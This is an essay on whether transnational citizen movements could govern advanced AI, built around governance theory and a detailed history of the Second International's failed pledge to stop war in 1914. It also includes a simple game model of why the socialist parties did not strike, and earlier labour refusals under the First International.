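# Can non-state transnational movements govern a strategic technology?

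## What it means for a movement to govern a technology

A non-state transnational movement is an organised body of people in several countries who act together and take orders from no government. Examples include the socialist Internationals, the Red Cross, the world's scientific unions and, more loosely, the engineers who maintain the internet's technical standards. Such movements have repeatedly tried to control matters that governments regard as their own business, such as war, weapons, research and shared infrastructure. Advanced artificial intelligence is now one of these matters. Companies build it, governments want it, and many citizens want a say in whether and how it goes ahead. The question is whether those citizens could control it through their own cross-border coalition, or can only ask governments to act.

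That depends a good deal on what counts as control.

### Governing and influencing

In *Who governs the globe?*, Avant, Finnemore and Sell (2010) argue that somebody must be doing the work of "global governance", although scholars tend to write about it as if it simply happened. They count international organisations, corporations, professional associations and advocacy groups as governors alongside states. These actors govern because they have authority, defined as "the ability to induce deference in others". To defer is to follow a decision because of who made it, whether or not one agrees. A patient defers when she takes a pill because her doctor prescribed it, but not when she reads the trial results her doctor gave her and makes up her own mind, even though the doctor has influenced her.

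Those who govern make decisions that others follow, while those who only influence supply reasons or pressure to whoever decides. Desentis's (2019) reading notes on the opening chapter of *Who governs the globe?* list five reasons others might follow a governor's decisions: the office the governor holds, a grant of power from someone higher up, expertise, moral principle, or a record of getting things done.

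Deference is still a loose test. Avant, in an interview for UC Irvine's *Who governs the globe?* (2011), described governing as a series of tasks that begins with setting the agenda and continues through making rules, monitoring, enforcement and adjudication. By this definition, a charity that gets AI safety onto a summit's agenda has done some governing, even though every AI laboratory remains free to carry on as before.

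Control in the stricter sense requires the power to set a rule, see whether people keep it, penalize those who break it, and keep doing so against a government's opposition. Football has examples of all four. A small international board writes the offside rule, and a referee and two assistants watch for breaches. A player who commits a bad enough foul is sent off and misses the next match. After Kenya's sports ministry disbanded the national football federation in 2021 and put its own committee in charge, FIFA, the world federation, suspended the country from international football in February 2022. It lifted the suspension that November, after a new government had restored the old federation.

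FIFA did not use force. Those who break a rule can lose a match, a licence, customers or the cooperation of colleagues, and any of these penalties is enough for the third power. But FIFA's position was relatively easy because Kenya's government wanted its team to play, only FIFA could let it, and no country's security depended on the result.

### What makes a technology strategic

A strategic technology is one so important to national power that governments will not leave it to private choice. Officials use the word freely and seldom define it, which is the complaint that Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, set out to answer. They proposed a formula:

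Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on people outside the transaction, so firms and individual armed services acting in their own interests will not give the asset the attention the country needs. Nationalisation here is the degree to which the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership.

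Because the three factors multiply, a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry but not strategic, because most countries can easily buy or build one. A new brewing technique might be very hard for competitors to match, but beer is not important to the balance of power. Any rival to ITER, a fusion project of 35 nations, would face enormous barriers to entry, but the project's gains will spread across countries. Aircraft engines are strategic because they score on all three factors.

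Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. Some assets are cumulative, meaning that a head start is hard for rivals to overcome, as with those engines. Others work like infrastructure and benefit a whole economy, as railways did in nineteenth-century America. The third kind creates dependency, because the asset has few suppliers and an enemy can cut them off. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply when the British blockade stopped Germany from importing any.

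Advanced AI clearly scores high on importance. Ding and Dafoe classed AI as a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. They thought it would take decades to spread if earlier technologies were any guide, but that timetable looks slow now. It also scores high on externality, because the benefits reach industries that paid nothing for the research and the harms cross borders. There is also a cumulative effect, and Erman and Furendal describe its result in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*: the work takes so many resources that breakthroughs come only from multinational corporations and start-ups with wealthy backers.

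Nationalisation is the uncertain factor. Open research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, let rivals share the gains. Ding and Dafoe expected armed forces to struggle to keep a long lead in uses such as image recognition, which build directly on public civilian research. But compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them, is scarce. A few firms control some steps in its supply chain, and governments can deny it to each other. The score is probably high for the most capable systems and lower for whatever is already openly available.

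The formula describes what leaders should treat as strategic, but leaders often get this wrong. In 1986 American officials labelled the entire machine-tool industry strategic, including standard products that several countries made. Meanwhile they overlooked the only company producing a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, until it announced in 1988 that it was closing. A movement has to reckon with what a government believes is strategic, rightly or wrongly, because that belief determines how hard the government will fight.

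The other consequence is more encouraging. A chokepoint is a step in production that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. Chokepoints make governments worry about dependency, but a refusal by a fairly small number of people at these points could also disrupt production.

### Delegated and entrepreneurial authority

Green (2014), in *Rethinking Private Authority*, distinguishes two ways a movement could get the right to make rules. Governments can delegate authority to a non-state body to make or apply rules, and can later take that authority back. For example, the Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply the laws of war. A non-state body can also gain authority on its own, which Green calls entrepreneurial authority, when others choose to follow its rules. Green reviewed a century of environmental rule-making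 and found that delegation had played a small but steady part over fifty years, mostly in carrying out treaties, while most of the entrepreneurial rules were less than twenty years old.

Her leading example of the entrepreneurial kind is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method companies use to count their emissions, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (2026) still introduces it that way. Two non-governmental organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published the corporate standard in 2001 after consulting hundreds of experts. *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (Green 2010) explains its success by supply and demand. Companies wanted a ready-made method to avoid the expense of inventing one, hoped for a head start on the regulation they expected sooner or later, and liked looking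 responsible. Governments supplied no method because the European Union and a bloc that included the United States and Japan could not agree on emissions trading. The two organisations supplied one instead, and by 2010 virtually every registry for reporting emissions used some version of their standard.

That is a real achievement, and the Protocol's makers exercised one of the four powers by setting a rule. As Green notes, nobody monitors compliance or punishes a breach, though some companies choose to hire an auditor. The makers also did not have to hold out against a hostile government, and they succeeded in an area that governments had left open.

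The example also transfers badly to AI because those expected to follow the Protocol benefited from doing so. Tim Büthe, a political scientist who studies private regulation, calls the people who are supposed to obey private rules "targets", and distinguishes them from the people who call for the rules and the people who write them. A rule that required AI companies to slow down, or to leave a profitable system unbuilt, would benefit its targets much less, and would need correspondingly more of the second and third powers.

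By contrast, a body with a mandate delegated by governments gains legal standing, and sometimes access and money. But those governments can withdraw the mandate, and they are most likely to do so when the body gets in their way.

### Three answers to the question

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, thinks that states make the decisions and other groups can only try to persuade them. Summarising his book *All Politics Is Global* in Cato Unbound (2007), he argued that governments with large markets write the rules that others follow. Agreement among the great powers, by which he then meant the United States and the European Union, is "a necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance of any issue. Whether they agree depends largely on how much changing the existing rules would cost domestic interests. In his view, campaigners can affect the process and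 win headlines and the occasional moral victory, but they seldom change the outcome for long.

Medicines are the awkward case for Drezner. Groups such as Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières pressed for public health exceptions to drug patents, and in 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization granted them in the Doha Declaration. Drezner replies that the victory did not last, because the United States later signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent terms. Private bodies also run important parts of the internet, but he says the great powers chose to delegate that work to them.

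Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He followed debates in the United Nations system and at the summits on military AI until mid-2025. He found that companies, experts and campaigners attended in large numbers, but states kept the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiations and the implementation of agreements. This is good evidence about those forums but weaker evidence about AI in general, because he studied cooperation among states, and a rule that companies or engineers made elsewhere would hardly show up in his study.

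Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave a different answer in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), arguing that movements change what states can do without serious consequences. In their best-known idea, the boomerang, activists whose own government will not listen send information to allies abroad, who take it to their own governments or to an international organisation. These then press the first government from outside, for example by cutting aid or shaming it in public. One of their main cases is Argentina under the military government that took power in 1976. Relatives and exiles documented the disappearances, human rights groups abroad publicised them, the United States cut military aid, and the disappearances declined.

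Keck and Sikkink argue that this works only when the network is dense, its information is reliable, and the target wants something that outsiders can withhold, even if it is only a good name. They also found that campaigns did best on bodily harm to vulnerable people, where a short and clear chain of causes led to someone responsible. AI only partly fits this pattern, because some of its harms have identifiable victims but the gravest ones that campaigners warn about lie in the future. The activists in the Argentine case also depended on backing from Washington, whereas the governments that matter most for advanced AI are the ones with the least to fear from outside pressure.

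Green holds that non-state bodies sometimes govern directly. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (1999), a collection edited by Claire Cutler, Virginia Haufler and Tony Porter, takes the same view and examines how firms write rules for themselves and for others where governments are unwilling to act. Ann Florini likewise argued against Drezner in Cato Unbound (2007) that governments are no longer the only regulators.

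This may well be true, but it may be of little use to citizens. Erman and Furendal distinguish three kinds of authority, based on knowledge, market position and moral standing. They argue that AI companies hold the first two and far outweigh the civil society groups that hold the third. If non-state actors governed AI, that might simply mean that the companies governed it.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a powerful government objects. Drezner expects the non-state body to give way or the government to bypass it. Keck and Sikkink expect a fight that the movement can win if it finds allies with leverage. Green's best case, emissions accounting, does not settle the disagreement because no government was trying to stop it.

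### The kinds of body that have tried

The historical record provides better evidence, because some movements did face that refusal over matters governments cared about far more than carbon accounts. These movements differed mainly in what they could withhold or offer.

Workers' organisations could withhold labour. The Internationals, successive worldwide federations of socialist and workers' organisations that began in 1864, went furthest in threatening to use that power against war, and the Second International fell apart over the issue in 1914. Smaller groups of workers have refused particular jobs or cargoes, which is less ambitious and easier to organise.

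The Red Cross offers help to all sides of a conflict and asks for access in return. It depends on neutrality, taking no side in word or deed, so that all sides will let it work. Scientific unions have expertise and the standing that comes from membership, and they can exclude a country's scientists. Researchers in a single field can also agree on a moratorium, a temporary halt to some line of work, in which case they both write the rule and must follow it.

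Treaty campaigns best fit Keck and Sikkink's description. They draft a rule, then look for governments willing to sign it, so they need the states whose conduct they want to change. The technical bodies behind the internet and open standards do not need states for their daily work, since their rules spread when engineers adopt them. Drezner, though, would ask who allowed them to work this way.

The newest candidates are employees of AI companies and the public campaigns around them. The employees are near a possible chokepoint, but their position depends on the firms they might want to restrain. The campaigners are independent of the firms but have far less to withhold. A government, company or party with its own aims can also capture any of these bodies by taking over its direction. A captured movement may keep its name and members, and even enforce its rules, but it no longer holds the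 fourth power against the government or party that runs it.

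## How the Second International pledged to stop a war, and why it did not

The workers' movement had more to withhold than any other movement that has tried to control war. In 1914 armies depended on railways, shell factories and conscription, and across much of Europe the men who drove the trains, made the shells and were liable for call-up were voting socialist in growing numbers. Their parties belonged to the Second International, which socialists founded in Paris in 1889 after the First International had broken up. It claimed five million organised workers, and supporters nominated it for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913. For 25 years its delegates promised at successive congresses to resist war between the great powers. In the first week of August 1914 most of the largest parties supported their own governments instead.

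### A federation of parties that kept their freedom

Only the member parties could keep the pledge to stop a war, because no higher body had authority over them. *Socialism and the Great War* (Haupt, 1972), a history written largely from the International's own archive, describes a federation that left its members free on politics and tactics. For its first eleven years, the International had no permanent office, only a congress every few years. The Paris congress of 1900 set up an International Socialist Bureau in Brussels, and Camille Huysmans, a Belgian socialist, became its secretary in 1905.

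Delegates approved fuller rules in 1907, reprinted in *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*. Delegates at congresses normally voted individually, but if three nations asked for it, they voted by national section. Each section had between two and twenty votes, depending on its paying members, its unions and cooperatives, its political strength and the "importance of the nationality". Each section could send two delegates to the Bureau, and the Belgian delegates acted as its executive committee. Édouard Vaillant, a veteran French socialist, told his party in 1910 that the Bureau existed to link the parties and not to lead them. Only a congress could make decisions for the whole International.

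This arrangement gave the International one of the four powers and part of another. Its congresses could set rules, and its members could often see whether a party kept them, since parliaments vote in public. But the 1907 rules contain no penalty for a party that ignored a resolution. Each national section chose which parties to admit, and the Bureau became involved only when a rejected party appealed. The rules did not address government attempts to stop a party from keeping its promises.

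The Second International had reasons to keep its central body weak. The German party, the largest, worked under an emperor whose ministers did not answer to parliament, while French socialists lived in a republic and the Russian party was illegal. One set of orders was unlikely to suit all three. The collapse of the First International was also a warning. In *The Second International 1889-1914*, Joll (1956) blames that collapse on Karl Marx's attempts to dominate the organisation.

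### The pledges of 1907 and 1912

In August 1907, 884 delegates from 25 countries met in Stuttgart and considered four draft resolutions on war. August Bebel, who led the German party, offered a general condemnation of militarism. Vaillant and Jean Jaurès, the best-known French socialist, wanted to meet a threat of war with a general strike. Gustave Hervé, also French, proposed insurrection and military disobedience. Jules Guesde, who spoke for the French minority, wanted no special measures because he thought the general fight for socialism was enough.

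The Germans would not accept the strike, and Haupt shows that their public reasons changed little up to 1914. They argued that the country with the most disciplined workers would have the most complete strike and so lose the war to the country with the least disciplined. A strike would also give the German government an excuse to suppress the party, and it depended on a devotion to internationalism that few national parties could count on.

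A subcommittee built a compromise on Bebel's draft, and the congress adopted it unanimously. In peacetime, socialist deputies were to oppose armaments, refuse to fund them, and bring up young workers in a spirit of universal brotherhood. The delegates also recommended replacing standing armies with citizen militias. If war threatened, the workers and deputies of the countries concerned had to do all they could to prevent it, with the Bureau's help, using "the means that appear to them the most effective". If war broke out, they had to work to end it quickly and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalist rule. Rosa Luxemburg, a leader of the German party's left wing, drafted this last duty with the Russian Marxists Lenin and Martov.

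The operative clauses leave out the general strike. Instead, they include the statement that the International "cannot lay down rigid formulas", since action has to differ with the time and with each party's conditions. The delegates listed examples of what workers had already done, but no party had to follow them. British and French unions had come to an understanding after the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when their countries nearly fought over a fort on the Nile, and Swedish workers had helped to prevent an attack on Norway.

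That left the clause on military spending as the only duty anyone could easily check, because a deputy either votes for the money or does not. The promise to do "all they can" was much harder to check, since a party that held two rallies could claim to have kept it as easily as one that stopped the railways.

The unanimous vote on war was a bad sign. The same congress split 127 to 108 on colonial policy, but nobody voted against the war text because, as Haupt puts it, each camp could count it as a victory. Lenin thought the revolutionaries had beaten the reformists, the German leaders thought they had beaten Hervé, and Jaurès thought French policy had won.

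Vaillant tried again at the Copenhagen congress of 1910, where he and Keir Hardie, of Britain's Independent Labour Party, proposed naming the general strike as a particularly effective means of preventing war, especially in the arms, munitions and transport industries. The German delegates objected fiercely. Émile Vandervelde, the Belgian who chaired the Bureau, suggested that the Bureau study the proposal and the next congress take it up. Huysmans then asked every member party for its opinion, and four replied. Hundreds of trade unions received a questionnaire on the proposal, and eight answered.

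In the autumn of 1912 the Balkan states went to war with Turkey, and it looked as though Austria and Russia might join in. This time the International moved quickly. More than 250,000 people demonstrated in Berlin on 20 October, and over 100,000 outside Paris on 17 November. A week later some 550 delegates met in Basel for an emergency congress and adopted a manifesto without debate. The leaders had settled the text in private, partly to keep their quarrel over the strike away from the public.

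The Basel manifesto was politically bolder than the Stuttgart resolution. It declared that the coming war could only be imperialist, and that no national interest could provide even a pretext for it. It gave separate tasks to the socialists of the Balkans, Austria-Hungary and Russia, and the most important task to the workers of Germany, France and Britain. It warned governments that workers thought it a crime to shoot one another for the profit of capitalists, and that a war might bring revolution. But it did not say what action anyone would take. Jaurès defended the omission by arguing that the text prescribed no particular action and excluded none.

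The Balkan war did not spread after the International's leaders marched. Haupt thinks the demonstrations gave the International an illusion of power, which is understandable given that outcome.

In mid-July 1914 the French party made a last attempt to specify an action, voting 1,690 to 1,174 to endorse Jaurès's new text. The text called for a simultaneous general strike in all the countries concerned, to force their governments into arbitration. Jaurès insisted that the strike had to start before war was declared. Guesde called the idea high treason against socialism because, as the Germans also argued, the best-organised country would lose. The proposal was to go before the International's next congress, in Vienna, on 23 August.

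### From the ultimatum to the war credits

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June alarmed socialists no more than it did anyone else. In mid-July Karl Kautsky, the International's leading theorist, was planning a trip to Rome. Friedrich Ebert, one of the German party's two chairmen, was on the island of Rügen, and Victor Adler, the Austrian leader, was resting at a spa.

Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum on 23 July. Huysmans began telegraphing the next day to ask whether the Bureau should meet. On 25 July the German party's executive published an appeal warning of general war, although most of its members privately expected the conflict to stay in the Balkans. On 26 July Huysmans summoned the Bureau for the 29th.

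The protests began at once. On 27 July sixty thousand people attended a rally in Berlin, and French trade unionists demonstrated in Paris. On 28 July, the day Austria declared war on Serbia, thousands of Berliners filled 27 meetings and marched in the streets. Local organisations had arranged these protests without planning what to do next.

The Bureau met in Brussels on the morning of 29 July, and Adler spoke first. He said Austria's socialists could do nothing. Demonstrations had become impossible, the government would probably put industry under martial law, and talk of strikes was fantasy. He wanted to save the party and the thirty years of work that had gone into it. Luxemburg was outraged. Hugo Haase, Ebert's fellow chairman, told the Austrians their passivity was wrong, though he said Germany would have to intervene if Russia did. Jaurès vouched for the French government's wish for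 peace. Pavel Axelrod, a Russian delegate, said a war would bring revolution in Russia.

The delegates spent much of the day on arrangements for the congress. They discussed whether to move it from Vienna, whether London would do as well as Paris, who would pay, and whether alcoholism and the cost of living should stay on the agenda. The British and the Italians voted against bringing the date forward. Vandervelde remarked that if the powers took as long to organise the war as the delegates were taking to organise against it, everyone could sleep in peace. The delegates finally chose Paris, on 9 August, with the war as the first item.

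Six years later Kautsky wrote that nobody at the meeting had thought to ask what the parties should do if war broke out before the congress. The official record, which Haupt found and published, supports his account.

That evening Jaurès, Haase and others addressed an enormous crowd in Brussels and came away elated. The same day in Berlin, Albert Südekum, a Social Democratic deputy from the party's right wing, wrote to the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. He said he had spoken to Ebert and other leaders and could confirm that the party planned no general strike, partial strike or sabotage. Haase was still in Brussels and may not have known about the letter.

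The Bureau finished on 30 July with a short session. It asked workers to step up their demonstrations and call for arbitration, and asked the German and French parties to press their governments to restrain Austria and Russia. According to Vandervelde, Jaurès said before leaving that the crisis would have its ups and downs and then pass, like the Agadir crisis over Morocco in 1911. Also on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg told the Prussian ministers that they had little to fear from the Social Democrats, and Russia ordered general mobilisation.

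On 31 July the German government banned demonstrations. That evening in Paris a young nationalist, Raoul Villain, shot Jaurès dead in a café. Within hours the committee of the CGT, France's main trade union federation, gave up the general strike it had advocated for years.

Germany and France both mobilised on 1 August. At one o'clock that morning the French interior minister, Louis Malvy, had telegraphed his prefects not to arrest the people on Carnet B, a list of three to four thousand militants whom the police were to detain on mobilisation. He wrote that he had good reason to think he could rely on them. Huysmans sent the member parties a last circular postponing the Paris congress until further notice. Hermann Müller, of the German party's executive, reached Paris the same day to talk to the French socialists, but the two parties did not agree on any common action.

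On 2 August the leaders of the German unions agreed to call off all strikes and stop paying strike benefit for as long as the war lasted. On 3 August the party's deputies met in private and decided, by 78 votes to 14, to vote for war credits, the loans a parliament approves to pay for a war. Haase was one of the 14, but on 4 August, bound by party discipline, he read out the statement of support in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, and the whole group voted for the credits.

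Abstaining in 1914 would have had a precedent, though Bebel, who helped set it, had died the year before. Joll recounts that in July 1870 Bebel and his colleague Wilhelm Liebknecht abstained on the credits for war with France, because a vote against might have looked like a vote for Napoleon III.

French socialists also voted for war credits on 4 August, and Guesde joined the government later that month. Vandervelde became a minister in Belgium. Austria's socialists did not have to vote because their parliament was not sitting, but their main newspaper welcomed the German decision.

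Some socialist parties refused to support the war, but none came close to stopping its government. Serbia's two socialist deputies voted against war credits, although Austria had attacked their country. In the Russian parliament both wings of the Social Democrats, the Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks, declined to vote for credits and walked out, and a few months later the police arrested the Bolshevik deputies. In Britain the Labour Party supported the war while the smaller Independent Labour Party opposed it. The Italian party campaigned for neutrality and still voted against credits when Italy entered the war in 1915. Bulgaria's more radical socialist party, known as the Narrows, also voted against credits, and the Socialist Party of America condemned American entry in 1917.

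### Testing the explanations

Haupt distinguishes two events that accounts of 1914 often treat as one. By 1 August the International had failed to prevent the war, and over the next few days most of its parties accepted and supported it. A cause may explain one event but not the other.

The lack of a plan of action is the simplest explanation for the failure to prevent war, and a good one. On 27 July Ebert asked what the party was supposed to do now, and answered that it could hardly hold another Basel. The governments moved from ultimatum to general mobilisation in nine days. The Bureau met on the seventh day and left the decision to a congress due to meet eleven days later. If the Stuttgart delegates had named an action and a trigger for it, the parties would at least have had something to carry out, or visibly fail to carry out.

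But agreeing on a text would not have guaranteed action. The French party had chosen a general strike only two weeks before and did not attempt one. Its resolution called for simultaneous action everywhere, so the French could say that this condition had never been met. Haupt doubts that a vote for the strike in Vienna could have been enforced, and thinks it would probably have caused an open split with the trade unions. The lack of a plan also does not explain the vote on war credits, since refusing money was the one thing the Stuttgart resolution had made fairly clear.

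Mulholland (2015) argues in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?* that most socialists had accepted national defence long before 1914, and that the parties were therefore trying to apply their principles when they rallied to their governments. The Stuttgart delegates had praised "the democratic organization of national defense". Bebel told his party that year that it would be a sad thing if Social Democrats could not tell an aggressive war from a defensive one. The statement Haase read out on 4 August appealed to the same doctrine, claiming that the International supported every people's right to defend itself.

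This explains why the German deputies did not feel like traitors, and why French socialists, who expected a German invasion, had even less difficulty. The principle was useless as a guide to joint action because German socialists saw a defensive war against the Russian tsar, French socialists saw one against the Kaiser, and both could be sincere. Christian Rakovsky, a socialist active in Romania, observed in 1915 that each party had blamed its own government before the war and now blamed the other side's.

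Kautsky had seen the problem in 1907 and rejected the distinction between aggressive and defensive wars as out of date, though he soon softened his position. The Basel delegates had gone further and declared in advance that no national interest could justify the war they feared. The parties did have a doctrine of national defence, but the International had adopted a text that contradicted it, and in August they followed the older doctrine. The Serbian deputies had the best claim of anyone to be defending their country and still voted no, which suggests that the doctrine allowed a yes vote but did not require one.

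Haupt's explanation is that the leaders misread the crisis. They had watched several confrontations end in a settlement, and since 1913 many had come to believe that capitalism was moving towards peaceful arrangements between the powers. They thought their own governments wanted peace. Even Luxemburg, who was not naive about German militarism, wrote on 28 July that there was every reason to think the German government was not ready for war. The optimism of the Brussels meeting is hard to explain otherwise.

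Haupt also asks why larger crowds had turned out in 1912. Strikes and protests over the cost of living were common from 1910 to 1912, and he suggests that anti-war campaigns drew strength from this anger. Strikes became fewer after 1913. He offers this explanation as a subject for further research, and it is still unsettled. If he is right, the leaders could not have repeated the 1912 turnout simply by sending out the same telegrams.

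Haupt is more definite about the timing of popular patriotism. Many socialists later said that a wave of nationalism had swept them along. He replies that the evidence for such a wave among workers mostly dates from after mobilisation, and that the wave may have followed the socialists' failure instead of causing it. If he is right, the leaders gave up before the public had clearly turned against them, which weakens the claim that such a movement could never have worked. But misjudging the last week of July cannot explain what the deputies did on 4 August, when nobody was in any doubt about the war.

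Fear of repression explains that day better. Hendrik de Man, who interpreted at the Brussels meeting, recalled that the leaders talked above all about losing their organisations, with offices closed, newspapers silenced and even delivery vans requisitioned. The fear was reasonable, since the Kaiser wrote on 29 July that he would have the socialist leaders arrested if the demonstrations went on, and the German general staff had considered arresting them. The German party also had a great deal to lose, as by 1914 it had over a million members and the largest group in the Reichstag.

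The German Social Democratic Party had already survived suppression. Under Bismarck's law, in force until 1890, the authorities banned its meetings and newspapers and expelled its organisers from their home districts. Joll concludes that the main effect was to strengthen the party, which won 35 seats in 1890. The Russian socialists, who faced the harshest police in Europe, refused the war credits and went to prison. Repression seems to have most frightened those with the most property and the most comfortable legal position to protect.

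Lenin drew a harsher conclusion: the International failed because it was already dominated by "opportunism", its leaders having long since traded revolution for reform. Luxemburg called the vote a betrayal of the working class, but admitted that socialists, herself included, had overestimated how deeply workers believed in internationalism. Südekum's letter, the German unions' truce and the behaviour of the unions' leader, Carl Legien, all support Lenin's charge. Legien told French colleagues on 27 July that if war came, "we shall defend ourselves".

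Absorption into the existing order explains the union leaders' conduct well, but that of the party as a whole only in part. The same party leaders had brought huge crowds into the streets in 1912, when they were just as settled into German life. The split of 1914 also did not follow the old line between radicals and moderates. Guesde had spent years denouncing socialists who entered bourgeois governments, but he became a minister himself. Hervé, who had advocated insurrection, was a patriot by 1914. Eduard Bernstein, the German party's most famous reformist, turned against the war credits in 1915.

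Lenin later conceded more than his polemics suggest. In 1922, after founding the Communist International to replace the failed Second International, he told Soviet delegates to a peace conference that workers could not answer a war with a strike or a revolution in any simple sense. He wrote that ordinary workers' organisations were helpless once war was about to start, and that the great majority of working people would side with their own ruling class on defending the country.

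In the first months of the war, Kautsky replied to critics that the International was essentially a peacetime instrument and could not be an effective one in war. Luxemburg mocked this as a rule that workers should unite in peace and cut one another's throats in war. Kautsky's description was accurate, since the International had no rules or funds for acting once its members' countries were fighting, and its officials could barely meet. But he used its lack of the fourth power as an excuse, even though the Stuttgart delegates had expressly included a duty for wartime.

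I would not pick one winner from this list.

### Two parties and one strike

Even if the leaders of July 1914 had read the crisis correctly and cared only about peace, they would still have faced a problem of trust. Mulholland cites Francisco Herreros's 2003 analysis of the 1914 choice as a coordination problem. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a German and a French party must each decide whether to strike or back its government, without knowing what the other will do. If both strike, the war stops and each party scores 4. If both back their governments, there is a war that neither country loses outright, and each party scores 1. If only one strikes, its country is defeated and its organisation is destroyed, so it scores −8. The other party's country wins quickly, but the party feels guilty, so it scores 2.

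| One party's choice | The other strikes | The other backs its government |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 4 | −8 |
| Back the government | 2 | 1 |

A party that is sure the other will strike has no reason to cheat, because striking gives it 4 and backing its government gives it 2. But a party that expects the other to back its government will back its own too, because that gives it 1 and striking alone gives it −8. Both striking and both backing their governments are stable outcomes, so the parties can end up in the second even though they sincerely prefer the first.

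Let *p* be the probability that the other party strikes. Striking is then worth 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) on average, which comes to 12*p* − 8. Backing the government is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Striking pays only if

12*p* − 8 > *p* + 1

which means that *p* must be greater than 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

Nobody in Brussels on 29 July had grounds for that much confidence. Adler had just said the Austrians would do nothing. The German leaders had told their deputies in April that they would never commit to a definite strategy, and the French knew how often the Germans had rejected the strike. A loosely worded pledge added very little to *p*, because a party could keep it without striking.

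Reducing the loss from striking alone helps a good deal. If it falls from −8 to −2, striking is worth 6*p* − 2 and becomes the better choice once *p* is above 3/5. Money from abroad for the strikers' families would reduce the loss, and so would any action that left the country less exposed to its enemy. The Bureau had no fund for this.

Most of what the model leaves out makes the real position look worse. More than two parties mattered in 1914. If a strike succeeded only when four other parties all joined, and each decided independently, each would have to be about 95 per cent likely to strike for the original party to reach its 82 per cent threshold. The parties were also unequal, and the Germans had always objected that a strike would do most harm to the army of the country with the best-organised workers. Leaders also could not be sure that their members would obey a strike call, since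 railwaymen who stopped work after mobilisation would have faced military law.

Other omitted factors made cooperation easier. The parties could talk to each other and try to build trust over years, as Jaurès was doing until the week he died. They could also refuse war credits, which was less risky than a strike. Refusing would not have left any country undefended, since the governments had the votes to pass the credits anyway, and the Serbian and Russian socialist deputies did refuse. It would not have stopped the war, but it would have kept the parties on speaking terms while the war lasted.

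The payoffs in the table are also fixed, but governments could change them. Bethmann Hollweg chose to court the Social Democrats and present Russia as the aggressor, over the objections of people who wanted arrests. Malvy did not arrest the militants on his list. Both men made it easier for socialists to back their governments, and they did so within days, while the International was still waiting for its congress.

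## Labour refusals that worked, and an International controlled by one state

The general strike against war that French socialists wanted never happened, but workers had been making smaller refusals for decades, and some had succeeded. Most of these were about wages. The First International, founded in London in 1864 by British and French trade unionists as the International Working Men's Association, became known through a tailors' dispute.

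### Keeping strike-breakers at home

English employers often recruited on the Continent when their workers went on strike. London's builders tried to prevent this in 1859 by writing to workers' associations abroad, but foreign workmen came anyway and the builders lost. In April 1866 the skilled tailors of London's West End asked for a rise of a penny an hour, and their employers locked them out and sought replacements. Karl Marx's article *The International Workingmen's Association, 1866* reports that the employers recruited mainly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, so the International's secretaries published warnings in newspapers there. The International also helped to stop recruitment in Hamburg and Berlin, and the employers soon conceded the penny.

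The request was easy to grant. A Berlin tailor who stayed at home gave up only one job offer, while the London employers were losing their busiest season. *Transnational Cigar-Makers* quotes Daisy Devreese, who saw the International's practical value in its attempt to regulate the supply of labour across borders.

In 1867 bronze workers in Paris won a lockout after money arrived from London, along with false rumours that the English had inexhaustible funds. The International's General Council charged a penny a year per member, often failed to collect it, and in 1870 still owed £19 from a congress four years earlier. When some members suggested a public appeal for money, the general secretary, Johann Eccarius, objected that the worst thing they could do was tell governments they were poor.

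The International's reputation for stopping strike-breakers depended on continued success. The London tailors struck again in 1867 and lost, despite help from abroad. The French government prosecuted the International's Paris committee in 1868 and imprisoned its members. English unions lost interest once they saw that their Continental allies could not reliably keep strike-breakers away.

### The wars of 1866 and 1870

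War was a much harder problem for the International. *The International and the War*, a chapter from a history of the movement, says that the General Council spent five meetings on the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 before advising workers to be neutral in a conflict between governments. Two years later, with France and Prussia heading for war, the International's congress in Brussels called on workers to stop work if their country declared war. Marx, who was not there, called the idea "Belgian stupidity". He thought the working class was not yet organised enough to influence events decisively.

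Johann Philipp Becker, a German socialist living in Switzerland, had made a narrower proposal to the same congress. He wanted workers to refuse any job that helped the killing, such as making military supplies. The delegates voted for the general strike instead.

When war came in July 1870, nobody in France or Germany suggested a strike. The General Council called the war defensive on the German side. After Napoleon III fell and Bismarck pressed on to take Alsace and Lorraine, the Council told French workers to do their duty as citizens. Both judgements were reasonable, but the International had now supported national defence in each country in turn, 44 years before the Second International's parties did the same.

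The First International did not last much longer. In May 1871 the French army crushed the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, and killed or drove out many of the International's French members. The General Council and its critics were also fighting over how much authority the Council, based in London, should have. Marx led the Council's side, and the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin was its best-known critic. They also fought over money, because the Spanish federation resented the Council's stricter rules on fees. At The Hague in 1872 Marx's supporters expelled Bakunin and moved the Council to New York, where it faded until its last members dissolved it in 1876.

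### What workers did about Fashoda and Norway

By 1907 socialists believed they had had real successes against war. *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907* reprints the delegates' list of them, of which the two most impressive are Fashoda and Norway.

The claim that an understanding between British and French unions ended the Fashoda crisis is weak, because by the delegates' own account the unions reached that understanding after the crisis. The French government ordered its expedition to withdraw in November 1898. Historians usually attribute the withdrawal to British naval strength, France's need for allies against Germany, and the political turmoil of the Dreyfus affair. The unions may have helped improve relations later, but the two governments settled their colonial disputes in 1904.

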